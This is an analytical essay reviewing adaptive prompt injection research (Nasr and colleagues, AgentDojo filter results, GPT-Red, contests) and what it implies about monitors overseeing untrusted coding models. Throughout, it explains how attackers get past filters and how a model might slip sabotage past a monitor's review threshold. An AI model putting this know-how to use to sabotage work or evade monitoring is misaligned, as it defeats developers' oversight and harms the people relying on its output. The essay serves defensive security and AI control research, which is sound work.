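# Adaptive prompt injection attacks as evidence about AI monitors

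## What an injection attacker and an untrusted model each have to do

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read email, search the web, edit files or run code on someone's behalf. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, worded to make the system act against the wishes of its user or developer. Developers have tried many defences, including extra instructions, extra training and filters that screen incoming text. Most have done badly against attackers who can practise on them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences, most of them with success rates above 90%.

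Another danger is that the agent itself is the adversary. AI companies now use their own models to write code, and they cannot yet show that a capable model has the aims they meant to give it. One precaution is a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's work and flags anything that looks suspicious for a person to check. A model that meant harm would have to get its work past the monitor, much as an injection attacker has to get an email past the model that reads it. How well the injection results predict what would happen with monitors depends on how similar the two tasks are.

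### The planted email

Someone asks an assistant to go through their inbox and report anything urgent. One message looks like ordinary marketing, but an attacker wrote it, and it tells the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues used this scenario in a public contest in attacking AI agents (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

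The attacker here is an outsider who controls part of one message, but not the user's request, the developer's instructions or any other email. The assistant wrongly treats the attacker's text as an instruction it should follow, but it is not colluding with the attacker.

The difficulty of the outsider's job depends a good deal on preparation. In a static attack, the attacker settles the text in advance, for instance by copying it from a public list, and reuses it unchanged against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the text for the particular defence it faces. Revising requires something to practise on, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker sees everything inside the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The other two levels are both black-box, meaning that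 the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. At one level the attacker receives the model's scores or probabilities with each answer, and at the other only the final text or verdict. An attacker with no access to the target can still develop an attack on another system and hope that it works on the target too. Researchers call it transfer when such an attack succeeds.

### The code change and its monitor

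Suppose a company asks a coding model to fix a bug in its billing software, and the model returns a 200-line change. A second model reads the request and the change, then rates how suspicious the change is, say from 0 to 100. The company accepts the change if the score is low and sends it to an engineer if the score is high.

The coding model in this arrangement is the untrusted model. It is capable, and its developers cannot rule out that it would act against them. The rater is the trusted monitor, usually a weaker model that the developers believe is not working against them. If the coding model did act against the developers, it would have to write a harmful change that the rater still gives a low score.

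The two jobs overlap in one case. The monitor reads text that the untrusted model wrote, so a line in that text telling the monitor to give a low score would be a prompt injection. Most of what a monitor has to catch, though, is harmful work that reads like ordinary work.

Real monitors fit the definition of "trusted" rather loosely. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI built the monitor for its internal coding agents on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its leading models at the time. A monitor that shared the aims of the agent it watched could knowingly approve bad work. Injection experiments don't test for this, because they measure how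 easily text fools a model. monika_j and Hobbhahn distinguish the claims that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they deserve trust themselves. Injection experiments provide evidence only about the second claim.

A developer also doesn't have to rely on one model and one score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. They are meant to let responders step in before an incident escalates. The model-based reviewer is the layer most similar to the rater in the billing example and to the targets of injection research.

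### From a score to a decision

Monitors exist because people cannot read everything that agents produce. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the transcripts from this one incident after the fact.

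In routine use, a developer therefore needs a rule for deciding which outputs people review. Usually, any output that scores at or above a threshold goes to a person. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags. Review capacity, the number of cases people can read, limits how low the threshold can go.

Suppose ten of 10,000 outputs contain sabotage, and reviewers can read 1% of the outputs, or 100. The developer sets the threshold so that the 100 most suspicious outputs go to review. If six of the ten sabotaged outputs are among them, the reviewers read those six and 94 honest ones, and the other four acts of sabotage go through. The false positive rate is 94 out of 9,990 honest outputs, or about 0.9%.

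The developer might lower the threshold until the monitor flags nine of the ten sabotaged outputs. Suppose that takes 600 flags. The detection rate has risen from 60% to 90%, but the reviewers can still read only 100 cases. If they pick at random from the 600, they should expect to find one or two of the sabotaged outputs, fewer than before. If they read the highest-scoring cases first, they find the same six as before.

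So an untrusted model only has to make its work look less suspicious than the hundredth most suspicious output. Most of the outputs that look suspicious are honest work that happens to look odd, and the messier that honest work is, the easier it is for the model to avoid standing out.

The same trade-off applies to filters that screen for injections and to AI auditors of agent logs. Many of the attacks that succeeded in the experiments of Nasr and colleagues showed no obvious harm and no clear intention to override the user, so a filter could have caught them only by flagging far more benign text as well. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, meaning cases where an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. The models also raised some 3,000 false alarms for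 every 2,000 real catches, so two alarms in five were genuine, compared with six in a hundred in the invented example. Real sabotage is presumably rarer than reward hacking, and the rarer the target, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

The 1% in the example is also generous. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, which is at most one session in 10,000. The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed misbehavior. Unlike the monitor in the billing example, OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, so a flag could prompt a response to a harmful act but could not always prevent one.

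### Two ways to count a success

Reports of injection experiments use two success rates that are easy to confuse. Both are measured over scenarios, each of which combines a fixed set-up, such as the inbox with the planted marketing email, with an attacker's goal. The per-attempt success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-scenario success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds within the budget.

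In a hypothetical experiment with 50 scenarios and 80 attempts at each, 80 of the 4,000 attempts succeed, so the per-attempt success rate is 2%. The per-scenario rate, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one success, depends on how those successes are distributed. It is 80% if 40 scenarios have two successes each, and 2% if all 80 successes are in one scenario.

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 2%, the chance is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 80% for eighty. A per-scenario success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about an AI model trained to attack other models, handles this well by counting a scenario as broken if at least one attack succeeds and plotting the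 result against the number of queries.

Attack success rates per attempt and per scenario differed widely in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues recorded a 0.5% success rate for attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, yet contestants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and contestants broke it in all 37 scenarios. The success rate against Gemini was 17 times the rate against Claude per attempt, but just under three times the rate per scenario.

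Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 per scenario. If they had divided their attempts evenly and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the formula implies that they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 35%. The comparison is rough because contestants chose where to spend their effort, but such a large gap suggests that the chance of success varied a lot between scenarios. The average rate would then hide the difference between a few scenarios where the model was vulnerable and many where it held.

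The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Across all models, there were 8,648 successes from 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, which is 3.2% of tries or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per try. This is the right rate for a comparison with monitors, because an untrusted model can see how a monitor responds only by giving it something to review.

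### The question, and six things to record

The question is whether a high injection success rate should raise, lower or not change the estimated probability that an untrusted model can evade a monitor. To evade the monitor, the model must produce an output that does harm and scores below the threshold.

A finding raises the estimated probability that a monitor is weak only if the finding is more likely when the monitor is weak than when it is sound. Suppose someone starts at 50%. They think researchers would report high injection success 90% of the time if the monitor were weak and 80% of the time if it were sound, because email assistants are easy to fool either way. Such a report should raise their estimate to 53%. If they instead put the second figure at 30%, because they think the same flaw would make both systems fail, the report should raise their estimate to 75%. The size of the increase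 depends mostly on their belief about a common cause and little on how high the success rate is.

An experiment that reports a high attack success rate could lower the estimate of how often an untrusted model would get past a monitor. Suppose attackers succeed 95% of the time after hundreds of tries with full information about each failure, but only 2% of the time on their first try. If a monitor gives an untrusted model one try and no information, the 2% is the relevant figure, and someone who had expected a higher rate has reason to be a little less worried.

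Developers have more direct evidence about their monitors than injection results. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates static evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and discusses the limits of each. Injection results come from other systems and other attackers, so they matter most where these tests are limited.

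How much they matter in a given case turns on the conditions under which the attackers worked. Security researchers set these out in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, controls, knows and can try. For comparing injection experiments with monitors, six things need recording each time:

1. The attacker's goal. In the email scenario the assistant had to take one particular action and then give an answer with no trace of it. An untrusted model might settle for any of many different harms.
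2. What the attacker controls. The attacking model of Wallace and colleagues could alter a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. A coding model writes its whole output.
3. Prior knowledge. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to trigger, though not the full definitions of the agent's tools. Dziemian and colleagues call this more permissive than typical real-world conditions.
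4. The query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may test candidates on the target. Wallace and colleagues limit it. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, and leave aside how much work it takes to break.
5. Feedback, or what the attacker learns from a test. It ranges from a full transcript with scores down to one bit (flagged or not flagged) or nothing. When Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against filters, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The attacker in *GPT-Red* sometimes saw everything the target did after reading the injection.
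6. The cost of a failed try. A flagged query is a test that the defence marks as suspicious, and that may therefore have consequences for the attacker. In these experiments a failure cost little beyond time and computing power, and the attacker could revise and go again. An untrusted model that fails may bring an engineer to its work, and if the engineer recognises the sabotage, the developer may withdraw the model before it gets a second try.

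## Twelve defences tested against attackers that adapt

Developers usually test a prompt injection defence on a fixed list of attack texts, most of them older than the defence. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks had stopped almost every attack in such a test. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

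*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar result for eight defences, using 100 test cases and two agents built on small open models. The attacker was assumed to have the weights of both the agent and the defence, and so could use an algorithm to find text to add to an injection that would make the agent comply. Every defence let through more than half of the adapted attacks. One defence, a classifier trained to spot injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Outsiders seldom have the weights of a commercial model, and the result did not show how much an attacker could do without them.

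### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop that an adaptive attacker can use to improve on failed texts. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates the method that produces the next batch. They offer the loop as a standard for evaluation, under which a defence does not count as robust if any attacker following the loop succeeds.

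They ran the loop with four kinds of attacker. The gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a text would bring the model's output closer to what the attacker wants. The second attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write texts that score well. The search attack uses an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the better texts from earlier rounds. The fourth kind of attacker was human.

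These attackers needed different levels of access. Only the gradient attack required white-box access, and Nasr and colleagues used it on just one defence. The trained attacker's scores used the model's output probabilities. The search attack used the system's outputs and, against filters, the filter's confidence score.

More access to a model doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B with black-box search and with a gradient method, which uses the model's weights. Black-box search succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the gradient method. Picking changes at random did about as well as following the gradient. White-box results like those of Zhan and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to the most an attacker without the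 weights could achieve.

### Prompting, training and secret checks

The twelve defences fall into four families. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best on each defence and mostly kept the benchmark from that defence's original paper, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Static attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third prompting defence, RPO, targets jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. The trained attacker succeeded against it in 98% of cases.

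Another family of defences trains the model on examples of attacks. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for static attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded every time against StruQ, another injection defence, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier findings in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection against new ones.

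Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key, places the suspect text next to that request, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. The trained attacker got past it every time while redirecting the main model to a different task. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the outside text probably caused them.

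In the MELON experiment, knowing how the defence works helped the search attack, but the attack usually succeeded without that knowledge. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the rewriting model was not told how MELON works, and in 95% when it had the full description.

### The four filters

The remaining family, filters, is the closest to a monitor. A filter is a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe, and the system blocks whatever the filter labels unsafe. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is proprietary.

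The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with email, files, a calendar, chat and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a request from the user with an action the attacker wants, and software checks afterwards whether the agent took that action. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios and allowed the search up to 800 queries on each. The static attack is the template that comes with the benchmark. These are their results for two of the four models they used as agents:

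| Filter | Agent's model | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries, successes only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
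| None | GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | GPT-5 Mini | 42% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | GPT-5 Mini | 61% | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 90% of the scenarios against three of the filters, and in 71% of them against PIGuard.

The rows without a filter matter as much as the others because they show whether the filter made a difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack scored 0% and the search scored 75%, both with PromptGuard and with no filter at all, so PromptGuard had no measurable effect on either figure. The 0% reflected GPT-5 Mini's resistance to a well-known template, and crediting it to the filter would have been a mistake even before any adaptive attack was tried.

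PIGuard cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also cut the search attack's success rate by 29 percentage points on that model and by 26 on GPT-5 Mini. But it blocked harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72% to 54% on GPT-5 Mini.

Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduce usefulness, but in their own table the agent completed about as many tasks with PromptGuard as without it. PromptGuard also stopped the fewest attacks. They add that it is unclear whether the filters that showed some robustness would keep it if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. This matters for monitors because a company that can review only 1% of its outputs could not use one that flags as often as PIGuard. At a threshold that flagged less, PIGuard would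 presumably have stopped fewer attacks.

In the table, the search did better against Protect AI on GPT-5 Mini (81%) than against no filter (75%) because the two figures cover different sets of scenarios. Some of the attacker's goals involved stealing a secret, and the filter wrongly flagged the secret itself as an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues therefore left those goals out of the Protect AI rows.

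The filters are much weaker than the monitors that AI companies use. The version of PromptGuard in the human tests has 86 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading language model's, and it classifies a passage without access to the user's request. A monitor built on a large model can compare a code change with the request behind it. The failure of the small classifiers is good evidence that training on known attacks doesn't prepare a detector for new ones, but it is weaker evidence about detectors that can reason about what they read.

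### Counting the queries

Most searches that succeeded did so early, and the success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would use the remaining queries better than one long run. They also believe that a larger budget would produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, though they did not test this.

The median query counts exclude every scenario that the search failed to break, because a search that stops after 800 queries without succeeding has no count of queries until success. This makes the attacks look faster than they were. With PromptGuard and GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 60 of the 80 scenarios, and the median of 45 queries describes only those 60. So about 30 scenarios had been broken by the 45th query, which is 38% of the total rather than half.

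The gap is larger for PIGuard with GPT-5 Mini. The search broke 49% of the scenarios, taking a median of 82 queries on those it broke. It had broken only about a quarter of all the scenarios within 82 queries. Because it broke fewer than half in total, the median over all 80 is above 800 queries.

Even a fast search that breaks a scenario on its 45th query has failed 44 times first. Those failures include both texts that the filter caught and texts that got past it but that the agent ignored, so the count doesn't show how many queries were flagged. But if even a few were, a monitor's developer would have had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

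Success on the first try can be far lower. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested attacking models against defending models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could change its approach after seeing the defender's earlier responses. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn.

### What the search learned from a failure

The simplest way to score an attempt is to record whether it worked. Nasr and colleagues say that this gives the search no measure of progress, "essentially turning the problem into a random search". If the first fifty texts all fail, there is no way to tell which came closest. Output probabilities, another common score, were not useful either.

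They filled the gap with written feedback. The rewriting model received the agent's replies and tool calls, which showed whether the agent had ignored a text, considered it and refused, or started on the wrong action. A separate critic model read the same material and graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The filter's flag and confidence score also showed which texts it had barely caught, so the search could focus on those.

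These were generous conditions, in which even a flag gave the attacker useful information. A monitor that sends its scores only to the developer's staff would give an untrusted model much less to work with. (Other researchers have studied attacks that get only one bit per query, and these need different methods.)

*CoER* (2026) includes a small direct test of how much an attacker's success depends on feedback. In each of 1,187 cases, a trained attacker had at most three injections to use against an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B. It succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it could see what had happened to its earlier attempts and in 29.6% when it could not, a drop of about a quarter. An attacker can learn little in three tries, so the drop would probably be larger in a search that runs to hundreds of queries.

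### Search against people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls in response. They were not told which defence, if any, the agent was using.

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries, and contest participants broke all of them. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people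 spent much more effort on some scenarios than on others.

Success rates per submission were much lower than the 100% figure. Nasr and colleagues list 30 pairings of a defence with a model, and in 23 of them fewer than 10% of submissions succeeded. For the GPT-5 models, the rate never exceeded 2.4%.

The per-submission rates are also noisy. On five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably arose because different people tried the two versions, or because people solved one version and reused their text on the other.

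### A cheaper attacker with less information

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what an ordinary attacker could do on a small budget. The attacker does not know which defence it faces. It writes one injection, plants it where agents with different user requests will read it, and learns only how many of those agents followed it. It then rewrites the injection and tries again, for six rounds in all.

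With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. That is far below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard on their four models. Ma and colleagues used different models as well as a weaker attacker, so the gap can't be attributed to the attacker alone.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the agent. Against PIGuard, the same method succeeded 5.1% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These low rates are mostly due to the newer models themselves, since the adaptive attack succeeded only 8.7% and 1.8% of the time on them without a filter. Here too, the defence reduced usefulness, with GPT-4o-mini completing 67% of ordinary tasks alone and 44% with PIGuard.

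Ma and colleagues varied the number of rounds an attacker had against PIGuard and found a success rate of 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the success came within the first two rounds, which complicates the view that an attacker needs many queries. However, the attacker had a head start because each search began from existing attacks, and each round tested a text on several user requests.

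Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker more information, including PIGuard's own scores and the reason for each failure, and its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. According to them, once the rewriting model was told that the filter was catching its texts, it prioritised getting past the filter and produced texts too mild to influence the agent. They ran each configuration once and caution against relying heavily on small differences, so the drop may be partly noise. Even so, a filter's confidence score is not always as useful to an attacker as the results of Nasr and colleagues might suggest.

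The most relevant finding for monitors is that the adaptive attack against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to whatever the agent read, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. The attack succeeded in 54% of these cases, though there were only 24 of them, and in 17% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details. When the agent is already looking for things to do, the attacker's text doesn't need to sound like a command and can pass for ordinary data, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it. Monitors face the same problem with sabotage hidden in ordinary code.

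### Getting past the filter and moving the agent

When a filter is present, an injection must look harmless to the filter and still persuade the agent. The overall success rate combines the two, so it can hide how badly a filter has failed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures them separately. An automatic rewriter with black-box access paraphrased a set of injections, and two widely used detectors then passed almost all of them with high confidence. But the paraphrases persuaded the agent less often. The originals had succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the paraphrases aimed at one detector and 19.8% for those aimed at the other.

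The detectors caught almost nothing, although the success rates alone could suggest that they had cut attacks by half or more. The agent was protected because disguising a command made the agent less likely to follow it. An untrusted model that writes its own code has no second model to persuade, so disguise would not weaken its attack in this way, though the disguised code would still have to do harm. The share of attacks that the detector misses is therefore a better starting point for estimating how a monitor would perform than the success rate of the whole attack.

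### Newer models and defences that held

Newer agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection, even where measured success rates are low. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (November 2026) report that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks carried over from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents work on the same injection, share notes and can look up each other's best attempts. It succeeded even against the most robust models, and every target held up less well as the attacking models became more capable.

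Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, which gave the model less reason to refuse than a dangerous action would have. The scoring also gave partial credit, for instance when the agent used the right tool with the wrong details, so the attacker could learn from failed attempts. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual protections, so their results apply to the agents themselves and not to any filter.

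Some defences have done better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) introduces a defence called RETA and tests it on two small open models against six black-box adaptive attacks. The average success rate was 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other, and no single attack reached 10%. However, the same six attacks averaged only 12.5% and 5.0% against MetaSecAlign, which the search attack of Nasr and colleagues had beaten in 96% of scenarios. The two tests of MetaSecAlign used different models, but the six attacks were probably much weaker than that search, so RETA might do worse against a stronger attack.

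A more promising group of defences restricts what the agent can do, whatever it has read. Nasr and colleagues left out one type, in which the agent settles its plan before it sees any outside text, because its design would have blocked most of their attacks. They note that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Ma and colleagues tested one of these, CaMeL, on GPT-4o-mini. No static or adaptive attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 26% of its ordinary tasks, down from 67%.

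Progent is a looser version of the idea. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use for a given request, and a simple program enforces them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it on an agent running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then tailored an attack to Progent by presenting the harmful action as routine so that the rule-writing model would allow it. That attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

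Narisetty and colleagues stress that their test was small. It covered eight user tasks in each of three simulated workplaces, and in one workplace no attack worked, even without a defence. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and they did not search for a better one. They suspect that the template's polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey, which would be the same trade-off between evasion and persuasion that weakened the paraphrased injections. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

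Ma and colleagues provide somewhat stronger support, because they did run a search. On GPT-4o-mini with Progent, their adaptive attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases and the static one in 8.2%. On a second, more open-ended benchmark, the defence was almost unusable because the agent completed 7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 47% without Progent.

Progent uses rules to limit which actions an agent may take, not to detect suspicious work. A coding model that slips sabotage into a bug fix uses only the permissions it needs for the job. The rules could still limit the damage by keeping the model away from systems it has no reason to touch, but the monitor would still have to catch the sabotaged fix.

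## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, with and without access to the target

The search attack on the twelve defences used an ordinary language model that started from scratch in every scenario. Researchers can also train the attacking model with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A trained attacker can apply what it learned to a new target. This matters for monitors because an untrusted model may get only one try and no feedback, in which case its success depends on what it can already do.

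The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as the company had used for reinforcement learning on its recent products.

### How GPT-Red practises

Each round of training starts with an AI agent, called the defender, doing an ordinary job such as searching the web or making slides. The training software pauses the defender partway through. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and one place to put text. That place might be a single search result, the body of an email or a few files the job doesn't depend on. GPT-Red cannot edit the user's own instruction files, and the software rejects any attack that breaks the limits on format or length. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the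 original version of whatever it may edit.

GPT-Red can test drafts before it submits a final version. It saves a draft to a file and sends it to a tool, which runs the defender on the draft and returns results that can include a full transcript, the probability the defender assigned to each token, and feedback from other models acting as judges. GPT-Red gets a limited number of tests, and only the final version affects its reward.

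The defenders train at the same time as GPT-Red and earn reward for resisting its attacks and finishing the user's job. As they gradually learn to block the attacks that work, GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded GPT-Red for using its access to probe each one for its particular weaknesses.

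### The same scenarios with and without access

Wallace and colleagues compared attackers on scenarios from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 first wrote one attack for each scenario without access to the defender and did about as well as the human testers. It did considerably better once it could test its drafts. GPT-Red, which could also test its drafts, did better still. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%.

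Because GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, the comparison separates the benefit of access from the benefit of training fairly well. GPT-Red tended to run more tests than GPT-5.5, but it also succeeded more often with the same number of tests. The comparison does not include GPT-Red writing a single attack without access, which is the case most like an untrusted model facing a monitor for the first time. The 84% figure does not measure how often GPT-Red would succeed in that case.

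The gap between GPT-Red and people may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper calls the measure average attack success. In the original contest, the share of scenarios that people broke was far higher than the share of their attempts that worked. The 13% may therefore be closer to the average success rate of human attacks than to the share of scenarios people could break with enough tries. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

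### More tries or better tries

Access to the target might help only because it gives the attacker several tries. Wallace and colleagues checked this with an attacker that had no special training and had to make a defender break its developer's instructions. In one version the attacker ran its tests in sequence and could learn from each result, while in the other it wrote the same number of drafts independently. Success rose with the number of attempts in both versions, but it was higher when the attacker could learn, especially with many attempts.

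Learning from earlier tries doesn't always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an attacker model had ten turns to jailbreak a target and could see its own history. It did worse than ten independent repeats of its first turn would have, so the researchers dropped the later turns. Their attacker's single-turn success rate was about 20%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time, so there was little room for learning to improve the result.

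First tries almost never worked in the experiments of Jain and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 matches of up to fifteen rounds. By the last round, attackers had won 7.9% of the matches against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

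The rise over fifteen rounds does not by itself show that the attackers learned anything. The first-turn success rate against Gemini was 1%, and at that rate at least one of fifteen independent tries would succeed about 14% of the time. Against the other two models, none of the 315 first turns worked, but that is quite possible if the true rate was 0.5%. At that rate, at least one of fifteen tries would succeed about 7% of the time, which is close to the observed result.

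Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment on three of the scenarios, in which all attackers had a limit of fifteen tries. Attackers that could see their previous attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 matches, while those that could see neither won none of 36. The effect is large, but part of it may have come from not repeating texts that had already failed, which an attacker can do from memory without learning anything else from the target.

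The defender's memory also affects how often attackers win. Jain and colleagues normally didn't let the defender see earlier rounds, and in one set of matches the attackers won 57% of the time. They won 31% when the defender could see the earlier rounds, and 15% when Jain and colleagues rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. Each figure comes from only 54 matches, but a monitor that kept a record of one model's earlier outputs might likewise become harder to fool.

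### What different kinds of feedback are worth

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started mostly from injections they had found on real websites. Unchanged, these injections worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on which of seven AI agents read them. An automatic attacker then revised the failures, with up to 64 attempts per task. After each attempt, it received feedback on which parts of its goal it had not achieved, and another model analysed what the agent had done. Success rose from 0.5% to 65% against GPT-5.5, from 2% to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, and to between 79% and 95% against the other five. The researchers did not compare these results with 64 independent attempts, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from the feedback.

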